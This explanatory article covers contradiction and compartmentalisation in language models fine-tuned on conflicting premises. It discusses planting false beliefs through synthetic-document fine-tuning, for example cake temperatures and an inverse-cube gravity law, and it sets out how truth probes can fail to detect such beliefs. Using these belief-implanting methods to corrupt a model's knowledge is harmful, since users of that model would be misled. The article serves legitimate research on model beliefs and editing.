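# Contradiction and compartmentalisation in language models fine-tuned on conflicting premises

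## What it means for a model to hold conflicting premises

A large language model learns most of what it can report about the world in one long round of training on text, and its developers then adjust it in shorter rounds. A conflicting premise is a claim in the later data that contradicts either the earlier data or another claim in the later data. Some conflicts arise because facts change after a model's training data ends or because datasets contain errors. Researchers also add false claims deliberately to study their effects. The model may drop its old answer, waver between the old and new answers, repeat the new claim without using it, or give one answer in some settings and the opposite answer in others.

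### How training puts a claim into a model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, runs the model over a vast collection of web pages, books and code. At each position, the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. If a page contains "bake the cake at 350°F" and the model gave "350" a probability of 0.5, the loss there is about 0.7. At a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its outputs, to lower the loss.

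Fine-tuning continues the same training process on a smaller, chosen dataset. If the dataset consists of documents, the loss usually covers all of the text. If it consists of conversations, the loss commonly covers only the assistant's replies. Many experiments on conflicting premises freeze the original weights and train low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small corrections added to those weights. Where the original model uses a weight matrix $W$, the adapted one uses $W + BA$, with $B$ tall and narrow and $A$ short and wide. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix and an inner dimension, or rank, of 64, this means training about one million numbers instead of 67 million. Although the original weights are unchanged, this does not show that the old answer survives, because the correction can change what the sum computes.

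This loss has no term that compares two of the model's answers, so it does not directly penalise inconsistency. Training on a document that gives a temperature of 450°F raises the probability of "450" in similar text. Whether the change also affects a recipe or an answer about oven repairs depends on how these contexts share weights.

### Where the conflict can lie

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on thousands of documents in which professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, which conflicts with the 350°F it learned in pretraining. The training problem would be the same if bakers really had switched to 450°F last year. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can't distinguish a correct update from a falsehood when both contradict what it learned earlier. New claims do differ in how strongly they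 conflict with pretrained knowledge. Slocum and colleagues class the cake claim as "egregious", while an invented event dated after the model's training data ends contradicts little or nothing.

Training documents can also conflict with one another. Suppose half the documents give a baking temperature of 450°F for a newly invented cake, absent from pretraining, and the other half give 400°F. The model has no prior belief about the temperature, so the question is what it learns from the conflicting documents. In practice, this kind of conflict overlaps with conflict between fine-tuning and pretraining, because researchers often mix ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data, and some of that text may still give 350°F for an ordinary cake.

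A different kind of conflict exists only in the trained model, when it asserts 450°F but still represents 350°F as true. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this "internal inconsistency". Anyone can find contradictory documents by reading the dataset, but finding this mismatch requires measuring the model. Contradictory data need not produce a mismatch, because the model may simply have changed its answer.

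### Four outcomes for one cake

"Belief" is a convenient word for the thing at stake. In the sense used here, a model believes a claim if it stably answers, reasons and acts as though the claim were true, and the word implies nothing about consciousness. Since the definition covers reasoning and action, one question cannot settle what the model believes about cakes. Four requests do better:

- a direct question about the baking temperature;
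- a request for a recipe, where the temperature comes up in passing;
- an equipment budget for a bakery, with no mention of temperature at all;
- a critique of a recipe that specifies 450°F.

The budget is the least obvious of these. Slocum and colleagues used such an estimate because it depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. In an invented example, ten ovens at $12,000 each cost $10,000 a year to replace if they last twelve years and $15,000 if they last eight. A model that works from 450°F should give an estimate closer to the second figure without any prompting.

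| Outcome | Direct question | Recipe | Equipment budget | Critique of a 450°F recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | "450°F" | Preheats to 450°F | Assumes hot-running ovens that wear out early | Finds no fault with the temperature |
| Mixture | "450°F" on some tries, "350°F" on others | Either temperature, unpredictably | Sometimes the higher figure, sometimes the lower | Objects on some tries only |
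| Repetition without integration | "450°F" | Preheats to 350°F | Assumes ordinary oven wear | Calls 450°F too hot and suggests 350°F |
| Switching by context | "450°F" in the style of a trade manual, "350°F" in casual chat | 450°F in a culinary-school handout, 350°F on a family blog | Higher in a trade report, lower in a home baker's business plan | Passes it in a trade setting, objects in a home kitchen |

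Only under replacement does the model integrate the new claim, meaning that it uses the claim wherever it matters, consequences included.

Mixture and switching can produce the same tally, say sixty answers of 450°F in a hundred, but the prompt predicts which answer will come only under switching. A researcher who pools answers across many prompts and reports the average will therefore miss the difference. Repetition and switching also overlap, since one could describe repetition as a switch whose only setting for 450°F is the bare question. The behaviour is better described as repetition if the answer changes when the model has to use the claim instead of stating it, and as switching if the answer changes with the surrounding context while the task stays the same.

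Real models do not always fit neatly into the table's categories. Slocum and colleagues trained models on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One of these models used the law to solve physics problems, then correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. The model used the claim without endorsing it, which is close to the reverse of repetition, and the closest match in the table is switching by context.

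### Three ways to measure a belief

The most natural method is to ask an open question, sample an answer, and have a person or a second model judge which claim the answer fits. This is closest to what users see, but it is coarse. Answers vary between samples, and researchers tend to discard vague ones because they fit neither claim.

A second method offers the model two choices, (A) 350°F and (B) 450°F, and reads the probability of each letter directly, without sampling. If A gets 0.3 and B gets 0.6, the model favours 450°F by two to one. But this ratio shows only relative preference, since probabilities of 0.03 and 0.06 would give the same ratio even though the model would mostly reply with something else.

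The last method measures the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it processes a statement, instead of its answers. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a truth probe, on the activations from statements they know to be true or false. The probe learns a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. Researchers can then apply that sum to the activations from "cakes bake at 450°F" and "cakes bake at 350°F" to see which statement scores as more true.

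One reason these measures can disagree is that answering an open question is a different task from choosing among fixed options, even when both require the same information. *Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021) gives the example of Lucille, who cannot name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but says "yes, of course" when someone suggests Gretl. Seeing "350°F" in a list of options may cue a model in a similar way.

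Fine-tuning also affects the three measures unequally. Training on prose that gives 450°F directly changes the prose the model writes, but it changes multiple-choice answers and probe readings only as far as the update spreads. The three measures disagreed in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiments with wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The fine-tuned models' free answers were as wrong as the training data, but the models still assigned higher probability to the true answers in multiple-choice questions, and the trained kind of error became harder to distinguish from truth in their probe scores.

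A probe learns whatever separates the true statements from the false ones in its training data, which may not be truth. Slocum and colleagues warn that even if a probe can tell planted claims from ordinary knowledge, this does not show that the model disbelieves the planted claims. Still, different measures of belief do not usually disagree. In the tests by Slocum and colleagues, open questions and two-option questions gave similar results.

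### What can pass for contradiction

Models usually sample their answers, so some inconsistency is just noise. A model with a single degree of belief, which gives "450" a probability of 85% under every phrasing, will still produce some other answer at least once in twenty tries about 96% of the time.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn this thought into a test. For each case they assume a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, which every yes-or-no request $j$ reflects through its own response curve:

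$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \cdot \text{logit}(z)$$

Here $a_j$ is the decision, $\text{logit}(p)$ is $\log(p/(1-p))$, $\alpha_j$ shifts the point at which the model says yes, and $\beta_j$ sets how closely the decision follows the belief. The study infers $z$ from some of a model's outputs and uses it to predict the others, across 16 different requests, such as deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease or whom to suspect in the party game Werewolf. For highly capable models, the predictions put held-out answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time; weaker models did much worse. A single number therefore predicts much of what the highly capable models do, which makes "belief" a useful term for describing them.

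Smolin and Wilder studied uncertain cases, not planted facts, so applying the test to the cake takes some care. One fact is not enough to show a contradiction, because the curves can be adjusted to fit it. If the model says 450°F in 95% of direct answers and 5% of recipes, a different $\alpha_j$ for recipes accounts for the whole difference. The test needs many facts, some planted and some ordinary, sharing the same curves. If direct answers and recipes agree for the ordinary facts but differ for the planted ones, no single number per fact will fit, and contradiction is the better description.

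Ignorance can also look like compartmentalisation. A model may leave the bakery's budget unchanged because it never learned that hot ovens wear out sooner. Egan distinguishes ignorance from failing to use what one knows, and gives the example of a friend whose television went off in a power cut and who went upstairs to check email on the computer, despite knowing that computers need electricity. Researchers can check which applies to a model by asking it about the connecting fact directly, or by putting the claim in the original model's prompt and seeing whether its estimate changes. Slocum and colleagues ran the second comparison and found that the prompted models did use the planted facts in their estimates, so the models had the connecting knowledge, at least in those tests.

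A model that writes 450°F into a role-play or story at a user's request does not contradict itself. People distinguish asserting a sentence from reciting it, and language models make a similar distinction when they judge other speakers. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sentences of the form "the side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". The models were more willing to accept such a sentence when the speaker was reading its first half off a worksheet, by 40 percentage points on average and by 53 with step-by-step reasoning. This is evidence about how models judge speakers, but only weak evidence about whether their own statements are assertions or recitations.

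A more direct check for role-play is to withdraw the request or counter it. When Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a false claim was true, it did well on plain questions but gave up the claim when further instructed to scrutinise its reasoning. Training can make role-play harder to identify, though. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues generated some of their data by instructing a model to assert a falsehood, then deleted the instruction before fine-tuning on the result. A model trained this way keeps asserting the falsehood without being asked to, so role-play no longer explains the mismatch.

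### Two senses of compartmentalisation

Compartmentalisation is keeping what was learned in one context separate from what is used in another. The word covers two situations that philosophers of mind have already distinguished. In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) argue that people keep beliefs in separate stores, or fragments, and that context determines which one is active. On their account, the same belief can be stored in several fragments at once (Redundancy), and one fragment can hold a claim while another holds its negation, without triggering revision (Inconsistency).

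Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, use "compartmentalization" to mean duplicated storage. A model sees the same facts in English and in Swahili, fails to connect them, and learns them twice. This wastes data and capacity. In the worst case, a presentation that makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the data takes $1/\varepsilon$ times as many examples to learn. To isolate the effect, they split English text into eight artificial "languages" that differed only in their token numbers, and a small model then needed five times as many training steps to reach a given loss. This kind of compartmentalisation doesn't require conflicting premises, since both copies can contain the same value, such as 350°F.

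Egan illustrates conflicting beliefs with an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true, but each could guide him well enough where he used it. A language model, however, may not be a single believer. If it gives an oven temperature of 450°F only when playing a pastry chef and 350°F only as its usual assistant character, the beliefs may belong to the two personas. Smolin and Wilder leave that question open but suggest making it measurable by checking how closely beliefs agree between the candidate believers.

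Storing a fact in more than one copy makes it easier for a model to end up with conflicting versions of it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe a dog that learns in one room that a bell means food, unlearns it in a second room, and salivates at the bell again when it returns to the first. Similarly, training on English documents that say 450°F might change a model's English copy of the fact and leave a Swahili copy at 350°F. Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar split and did not find one. After training on English documents alone, their models gave the planted answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Scale may be part of the reason, since their main model had 70 billion parameters and Howe and Wingate's largest had about one billion. Conflicting answers also don't prove that a model has separate copies, because it could store both temperatures together with a rule for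 when to use each.

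## What theory predicts: replacement, mixture or switching by context

A model trained on two conflicting baking temperatures could learn one of them, a blend of the two, or a rule for choosing between them. For simple datasets, a short calculation shows which outcome gives the lowest loss. Switching does so whenever the text contains a clue to which temperature comes next, though other features of training push the model towards a single answer.

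### When documents disagree

The training loss scores each document separately, with no term for consistency between documents. Take the newly invented cake, and suppose a share $q$ of the documents gives 450°F, the rest give 400°F, and nothing else in the text tells them apart. If the model gives "450" probability $p$ and "400" probability $1-p$, its average loss at that token is

$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

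and the slope of this curve is

$$L'(p) = -\frac{q}{p} + \frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The slope is negative when $p$ is below $q$, zero at $p = q$, and positive when $p$ is above $q$. The loss is therefore lowest when the model produces a mixture in which each answer's probability equals its share of the data, which is called frequency matching.

A model that strongly favours the majority answer has a higher average loss than one that matches the frequencies in its training documents. If 70% of documents say 450°F, a model that matches the frequencies has an average loss of 0.88 bits per mention (using base-2 logarithms). A model that gives "450" a probability of 99% has an average loss of 2.00 bits, because its loss is 6.6 bits for each document that disagrees. A person who noticed the disagreement might look for the better source and settle on one answer, but doing so would increase a model's loss.

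A model that has learned a mixture can still give the same answer every time. Software that always outputs the most probable token will print "450" even if the model gives it a probability of only 51%. Comparing answers in pairs can also mislead. If half the documents give 400°F and the other half are spread evenly over ten other temperatures, a frequency-matching model gives "400" ten times the probability of each of the others, but no more than the others combined. Krestnikov, in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, therefore compares the correct answer with all possible wrong answers combined. When the training data was split evenly between correct solutions and solutions that followed one consistent false rule, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct ones 48.8% of the probability, close to the 50% that frequency matching predicts.

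When fine-tuning contradicts only pretraining, every new document may say 450°F. Then $q = 1$, the old web pages don't affect the new loss, and the best $p$ is 1. This favours replacement, but only in text like the fine-tuning documents. If the dataset contains no bakery budgets, the loss doesn't depend on what the model would write in one. Adding web text to the dataset helps preserve the old answer only if that text mentions it. Slocum and colleagues mixed 40,000 web documents with 40,000 synthetic ones, but a general sample of web pages probably contains few cake recipes.

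### What a cue is worth

Documents seldom disagree at random. Suppose half of them are culinary-school handouts and half are family blogs, and that 80% of the handouts say 450°F while 80% of the blogs say 400°F. The two versions are still equally common overall, so a model that ignores the type of document can do no better than 1 bit per mention. A model that uses it can give the likelier answer a probability of 0.8, and its average loss falls to

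$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

In general, if $V$ is the version and $C$ is the cue, the lowest achievable loss is

$$H(V \mid C) = H(V) - I(V;C)$$

Here $H(V)$, the entropy of the version, is the lowest possible loss without the cue. The mutual information $I(V;C)$ is the average number of bits that the cue reveals about the version. When two versions are equally common, the reduction in loss from using the cue depends heavily on how reliable the cue is.

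| How often the cue is right | Lowest loss (bits) | Saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 |

So training rewards switching by context, but only very slightly when the cue is weak. The best model also matches the frequencies within each context, so it still gives 400°F in a fifth of handouts. Across both kinds of document combined, its answers split evenly.

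The earlier text in a document is often the best cue to which version the document follows. An author who writes 450°F in the first paragraph will usually write it again in the fifth, and will choose a baking time to suit. Suppose five details in each document depend on the version. A model that treats them as five independent coin tosses has a total loss of 5 bits on those details. A model that infers the version from the first detail has a loss of 1 bit there and almost none on the rest. The loss therefore favours consistency within a document, even though it has no term for agreement between documents. This favours a model that learns both versions as consistent accounts and uses context to tell which one a document follows.

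We can't predict from this how the model will answer a bare question in a chat window, which resembles neither a handout nor a blog. The loss measures performance only on the training data, so the answer depends on how the model generalises.

### What pulls towards one answer

Shared weights are one reason to expect a mixture early in training and a switch by context later, if at all. A training step that makes "450" more likely after a handout's heading changes weights that the model also uses to process a blog. Until training finds an adjustment that responds to the heading, the two kinds of document push the same weights in opposite directions.

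A preference for simple solutions may add to this. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model of some data minimises $L(M) + L(D \mid M)$, the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data with its help. The training loss corresponds to the second term. On this view, a switch is worth having only if it saves more bits than it takes to describe. At 0.28 bits per mention, a switch saves 28 bits over a hundred mentions and about 11,000 bits over 40,000, so a larger dataset should make switching more likely.

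This is suggestive at best, since nobody knows how much complexity a switch adds to a real network, and ordinary training doesn't measure description length. Krestnikov ran two experiments to test whether compression explains which answers models prefer. Neither showed that it does, because false rules that took more constants to describe did not lose more probability once the measure included every possible wrong answer. There is other evidence for some kind of simplicity preference. In some fine-tuning experiments, narrow solutions were harder to learn than general ones.

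How far one change spreads may also depend on how a model stores what it knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) contrasts two pictures of human belief. If beliefs are like a map, moving a mountain north changes its distance from everything else at once. If they are like sentences, changing "15 km north of the river" to "20 km north of the river" leaves every other sentence unchanged until the believer works out what follows. The map picture explains why updating is easy but has trouble explaining inconsistent beliefs, unless a believer has several maps.

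Training documents can spell out the consequences of a planted claim, so that the loss trains them directly and the model doesn't need to derive them. Slocum and colleagues generate their documents from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including its likely consequences. The description also settles questions that the bare claim leaves open, such as whether an inverse cube law of gravity would change the length of the year or something else would preserve it. The researchers found that varied documents spread a claim further than paraphrases of the description did.

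Slocum and colleagues also gave their models a seemingly perfect cue by putting a short tag at the start of every synthetic document and adding ordinary web documents without it. The models still used the planted claims in tasks that looked nothing like the tagged documents, such as writing code for a smart oven, so an available cue was not enough to produce switching. The mutual information formula may explain this result. The web documents rarely gave a rival version, so the tag helped predict whether the subject would come up but was of little use in predicting which version would appear. This explanation also fits the models trained without the tag and the web text, which tended to mention the planted fact in answer to unrelated questions.

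### Beliefs in fragments

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis described his own mind as something close to two consistent stories and a way of choosing between them. He had believed that Nassau Street ran in one direction, that the railway ran in another, and that the two were parallel. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, yet these beliefs did not lead him to believe everything. Some logicians would weaken the rules of inference so that a contradiction no longer implies everything. Lewis kept the rules and proposed that his beliefs lay in overlapping fragments, each consistent, which "came into action in different situations". One fragment contained the direction of the street, another contained the direction of the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel.

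On this account, someone believes a claim if at least one fragment contains it. No fragment contained all three claims together, so Lewis never believed their conjunction. People avoid trouble from such inconsistencies by not combining fragments when they reason. When Lewis noticed the conflict, he gave up both of his old directions and came to think that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

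Lewis applied the idea to data banks and encyclopedias as well as to people, so it can describe a language model without any assumption about minds. It predicts that a model with two fragments will pair 450°F with early oven wear and 400°F with ordinary wear, and will rarely mix the fragments by pairing 450°F with ordinary wear. Lewis also allows for a stricter rule, on which a claim counts only if every fragment contains it. Under that rule, a model that says 450°F in handouts and 400°F in blogs believes neither figure, whereas it believes both if one fragment is enough.

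Place or occasion may not be enough to separate the fragments. Egan adapts a case from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which a chess player makes shrewd moves while giving his friends sincere but terrible advice. One body of belief guides his play and, at the same time, another guides his advice. Egan compares a fragmented believer to someone with an atlas who uses different pages for different purposes. New evidence may correct some pages and miss others. If it corrected every page, repeated learning would gradually remove the differences.

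Egan suggests that compartmentalisation can be useful when a mind can't avoid forming some beliefs unreliably, because keeping those beliefs apart may limit their effect on its reasoning and behaviour. The same could hold for a model with errors in its fine-tuning data. Using the false temperature only in text that resembles the faulty documents would do less damage than using it everywhere.

If a theorist may add a new fragment for each odd answer, the theory can fit any behaviour. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that the idea is empty even when theorists use it sparingly, because calling a fragment "active" just means that the person is disposed to act on the beliefs in it. The theory then amounts to the claim that people act on a belief when they are disposed to act on it. Psychologists could specify the conditions under which people use each belief, but Norby thinks those conditions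 would then explain the behaviour without fragments. The conditions may also differ from belief to belief. A picture of an octopus can bring to mind what someone knows about octopuses but not what they know about spiders, even if the brain stores both in the same memory system.

This objection has less force for fine-tuned models, because an experimenter can choose the cue before training and predict the answers from it. But Norby is right that we can say "the answer depends on the heading" without mentioning fragments. The term is useful only if beliefs switch in groups, for example if temperature, baking time and oven wear all change together when the heading changes. If each detail responds to its own cues, a list of cues describes the model better.

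### How much incoherence a believer can have

Lewis assumed that there were beliefs to divide. For holists, that depends on how the beliefs are connected. Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* describes holism as the doctrine that what a belief is about depends on its place in a whole web of beliefs. W. V. O. Quine held a related view about evidence, that a single statement has no empirical content of its own and that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism*). This is a difficulty for anyone who plants one false claim, such as the inverse cube law, because the claim alone does not determine which other beliefs have to change.

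The philosopher Donald Davidson held that we can interpret someone only if they show some coherence. If a model generated "cakes bake at 450°F" along with a denial that 450 is more than 350, or that ovens get hot, it would be unclear whether the first sentence was about temperature. In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) argues that having a mind requires a large measure of rationality. He also warned, in a passage quoted in *A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will*, that if we attribute incoherence too freely, we lose the background of rationality we need to diagnose it.

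Davidson's view conflicts less with Lewis's than it seems to, because Davidson still had to explain self-deception. He distinguished accepting a contradiction from accepting two contradictory claims and holding them apart, and he thought the second required a mind with several partly independent structures. Both views therefore allow a local conflict, such as one planted temperature in a model that is otherwise sensible about baking. If a model's answers changed with every rewording on every subject, Davidson's view would imply that it had no beliefs at all, and therefore no contradictory ones.

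### Whether models ought to be coherent

Researchers also dispute whether contradiction is a fault in a language model at all. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that it is not a fault in a model with only pretraining. A false belief is defective because it is false, whereas a false daydream isn't. The internal states of a pretrained model function to predict text, and text from the web contradicts itself, so a state that helps to reproduce the contradictions is working properly. The same would hold even if the model had learned a picture of the world, because a false but simpler picture would serve its purpose no worse if it predicted the text equally well. Hofweber and colleagues call such a system arational. Like a toaster, it can't break the norms of rationality because they don't apply to it. They argue that people are different because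 people learn from a world that contains no contradictions, even if the evidence about it is mixed.

Later training can change what a model's internal states are for. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kinds of answer they rate highly. If the raters reward truthfulness, truth becomes part of the purpose of those states, and contradictions between them hinder it.

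Hofweber and colleagues extend this to degrees of belief. To measure a model's credence in a claim, they propose asking "Is it the case that…?" and dividing the probability of all the ways of saying yes by the combined probability of all the ways of saying yes or no. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that cakes bake at 450°F and also 0.7 that they don't. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Whichever claim is true, this model scores $0.3^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.58$. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, it would score 0.50. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that incoherent credences always have a coherent alternative that scores better whatever the facts are. Incoherence is therefore a defect in a system that aims at truth, and the system could remove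 it without new evidence.

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge one weakness in their account, which is that human raters reward what they believe, even when it is false. Planted facts raise another difficulty. On their account, coherence norms apply to a model however it reached its present state, including through editing and fine-tuning, as long as it still aims at truth. It is hard to say whether a model still does so after synthetic document finetuning, which returns to the pretraining loss on text that is often false by design.

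Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject the argument that a language model can't know anything because it only predicts sequences. They reply that a system's goal does not show how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in many matters because doing so helps them reproduce. A model might likewise represent which sentences are true because that improves its predictions.

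They propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like:

- accuracy, on questions where the model should know the answer;
- coherence, including the same reading when a sentence changes its wording but not its meaning;
- uniformity, so that one method of reading the representation works across subjects;
- use, meaning that the representation helps to determine what the model writes.

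A representation can meet each of these standards to a different degree, and no single one is enough. Coherence is too easy to satisfy, since "most Westerners believe this" can be nearly as consistent as "this is true". Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence as a reason to describe a model as having beliefs, while Hofweber and colleagues treat it as a requirement that applies to a model once it has them.

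Hofweber and colleagues could accept that a pretrained model tracks the truth and still deny that it does anything wrong when it stops doing so. The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions. The graded standards are more useful for measuring what fine-tuning has done, because they allow a model to be a believer in general but a poor one about cakes. They also make compartmentalisation a matter of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model that tracks truth by separate means in separate subjects has beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation.

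Whether a contradiction is an error depends on what the model was trained to do. Released models have usually been pretrained on contradictory text and later trained for truthfulness. If such a model contradicts itself, it may be failing to be coherent or succeeding at modelling its data, and Hofweber and colleagues point out that its answers alone can't show which. They suggest training models from scratch on text whose consistency the experimenter controls. If that text contained no contradictions, any contradiction in the model would come from the model rather than its data.

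## Models trained on data that contradicts itself

Training a model from scratch lets an experimenter choose every contradiction in its data. Krestnikov did this with 5,000 computer-generated problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. Nothing in the problem indicated which solution would follow, so a model that matched the frequencies in its data would give each solution half the probability.

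In one dataset, the wrong solutions contained random errors. One solution might simplify $6x + 15 - 4x$ to $2x + 11$ instead of $2x + 15$, and the next would contain an unrelated error. In the other dataset, the wrong solutions followed a single false rule for each type of problem, such as expanding $a(b + c)$ to $ab + c$. A model can learn such a rule in the same way that it learns correct algebra.

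### Counting every wrong answer

Researchers usually score these models by comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution and counting how often the correct one gets more probability. A model scores higher on this measure when it divides its probability among several errors, as with the cake temperatures spread over ten values. This happens here even though the data contains only one wrong solution per problem, because a model that hasn't memorised which error belongs to which problem spreads its probability over all the plausible errors, and the one in the data gets only part of it.

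Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for a problem, 12 on average, and computed an aggregate share:

$$S = \frac{p}{p + w}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the correct solution and $w$ is the combined probability of all the wrong solutions on the list.

A frequency-matching model scores 0.5 on this measure however many wrong solutions there are, because the wrong solutions together still receive half the probability.

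How strongly models appear to prefer correct solutions depends heavily on the measure. In models with 86 million parameters that learned from random errors, the correct solution beat the error in the data in 87.4% of pairs. It held 77.6% of the two solutions' combined probability, and 59.0% when the total included every possible error. The models did prefer correct solutions, but counting pairs makes their advantage over an even split look about four times as large as it is when every possible error is included.

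| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Small models are poor at arithmetic and assign some probability to wrong answers whatever data they are trained on, so the low figures at the top of the middle column don't show that they prefer errors. In a related test with no false rule in the training data, the smallest models assigned only 64.1% of the probability to correct answers, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

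The false rule did about as well as the correct one at every size. It had a slight lead because its solutions were 0.58 tokens shorter on average, and each extra token multiplies a solution's probability by a number below one. Among solutions of equal length, the correct share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. The result also held for ordinary prose. When half the Wikipedia paragraphs in a dataset had consistent substitutions, such as "Japan" for every "France", models preferred the original paragraph in only 46 to 49% of pairs.

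The contrast probably arises because a model can apply the rules of correct arithmetic to many problems, whereas it has to memorise each random error separately. It can apply a consistent false rule just as widely as a correct one. If so, the model gives correct answers higher probability because they are predictable, and they lose this advantage when the errors are predictable too.

When false solutions all follow one consistent rule, models tend to prefer whichever solution is more common in the training data. When 60% of the solutions used the false rule, the smallest models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. Random errors have less effect, even when they outnumber correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched the training frequencies would give the correct solution 20% of the probability, but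 the 86-million-parameter models gave it 36.1%.

The difference between the two kinds of error is also visible from the answers alone. When the 86-million-parameter models always chose the most probable next token, those trained on random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained on the false rules. Part of this gap arises because random errors can split the remaining probability among different wrong answers, leaving the correct answer as the most probable.

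The one exception to the pattern is a single false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct. This rule did lose probability, with a correct share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it. So consistency alone doesn't guarantee that a false rule stays as probable as the correct one.

### Errors the model can predict

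A further experiment kept the list of possible wrong answers fixed and varied how one was selected for each problem. Each false answer to a multiplication was the true product plus one of ten offsets. In one dataset, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the offset, a rule that a model could learn. In the comparison dataset, the offset was random. The models had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters and were tested on problems they had not seen in training.

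The correct share was between 54.5% and 56.8% with random selection, and fell to between 43.1% and 44.7% with the learnable selector. It was between 47.6% and 49.2% when the selector depended on two or three digits and was harder to learn. A single consistent rule again gave almost exactly 50%.

Krestnikov cautions against reading a share below half as a preference for falsehood. In the models with 474 million parameters, the correct answer held 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the false answer that the selector picked. Together, the two figures imply a split of very roughly 43% for the correct answer, 23% for the selected false one and 33% for other wrong answers that the selector would never have chosen. Because the data gave those other answers no support, their share suggests that the models were partly unsure of the arithmetic. The two datasets also contained different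 problems, so the models may have learned multiplication better from one than from the other.

Krestnikov withdrew three claims from an earlier version of the study. The first was that models penalise false systems more heavily when their descriptions are longer. The main evidence was an experiment in which the data used several false rules instead of one. Going from one rule to two raised the score in pairs from 47% to 79%, but the correct share went from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the whole increase came from splitting the false answers between two rules. The other two claims were that consistent errors do better than chance, which was an effect of length, and that models of every size prefer correct answers. The study still concludes that the training objective gives no general advantage to truth. These models filtered out unpredictable errors to a modest degree and mostly did not filter out errors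 with a learnable pattern.

### Two biographies for one person

Mathematical errors conflict with a system that a model can work out. Facts about people are more arbitrary, which makes them closer to the newly invented cake. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, fine-tuned four pretrained models on biographies of 2,000 fictional people. Half of the people had one biography each, and the other 1,000 had two that disagreed about the person's university or employer. Niels Cavalli, for instance, attended the University of Ukopnwm in one and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. These university names are random strings of letters, so pretraining could not have favoured either. For comparison, the researchers trained a clean twin of each model on the same data without the second biographies.

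The models came close to frequency matching. GPT-2 XL gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and the two averages differed by less than 0.02 in each of the other three models. The clean twins gave the one remaining answer a probability between 0.60 and 0.66.

Although the two universities had similar probabilities on average, GPT-2 XL usually favoured one of them for a given person. The two probabilities differed by 0.27 on average for a single prompt, but the differences cancelled out across people. The favoured university also changed with the wording. Across five phrasings of the same prompt, each university ranked first at least once for 49% of people in GPT-2 XL and for 65 to 69% in the other models.

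This resembles switching by context, since the prompt affects which answer appears. However, Pham and colleagues assigned the phrasings to biographies at random, so no phrasing was consistently paired with one version across the whole group, and nobody could have predicted which university a given phrasing would elicit. The result fits a mixture in which small differences in wording can change the answer.

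### Reading a prediction before it is finished

Pham and colleagues then looked for the place in the network where the two answers compete. Each layer of a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, adds something to a running vector called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens is a technique that applies this final step early. If $x^l$ is the vector at layer $l$, then

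$$P^l = \text{softmax}(W_U x^l)$$

is roughly the prediction that the model would make if it stopped there. Comparing the prediction just before and just after one part of a layer shows how much that part raised or lowered each university's probability.

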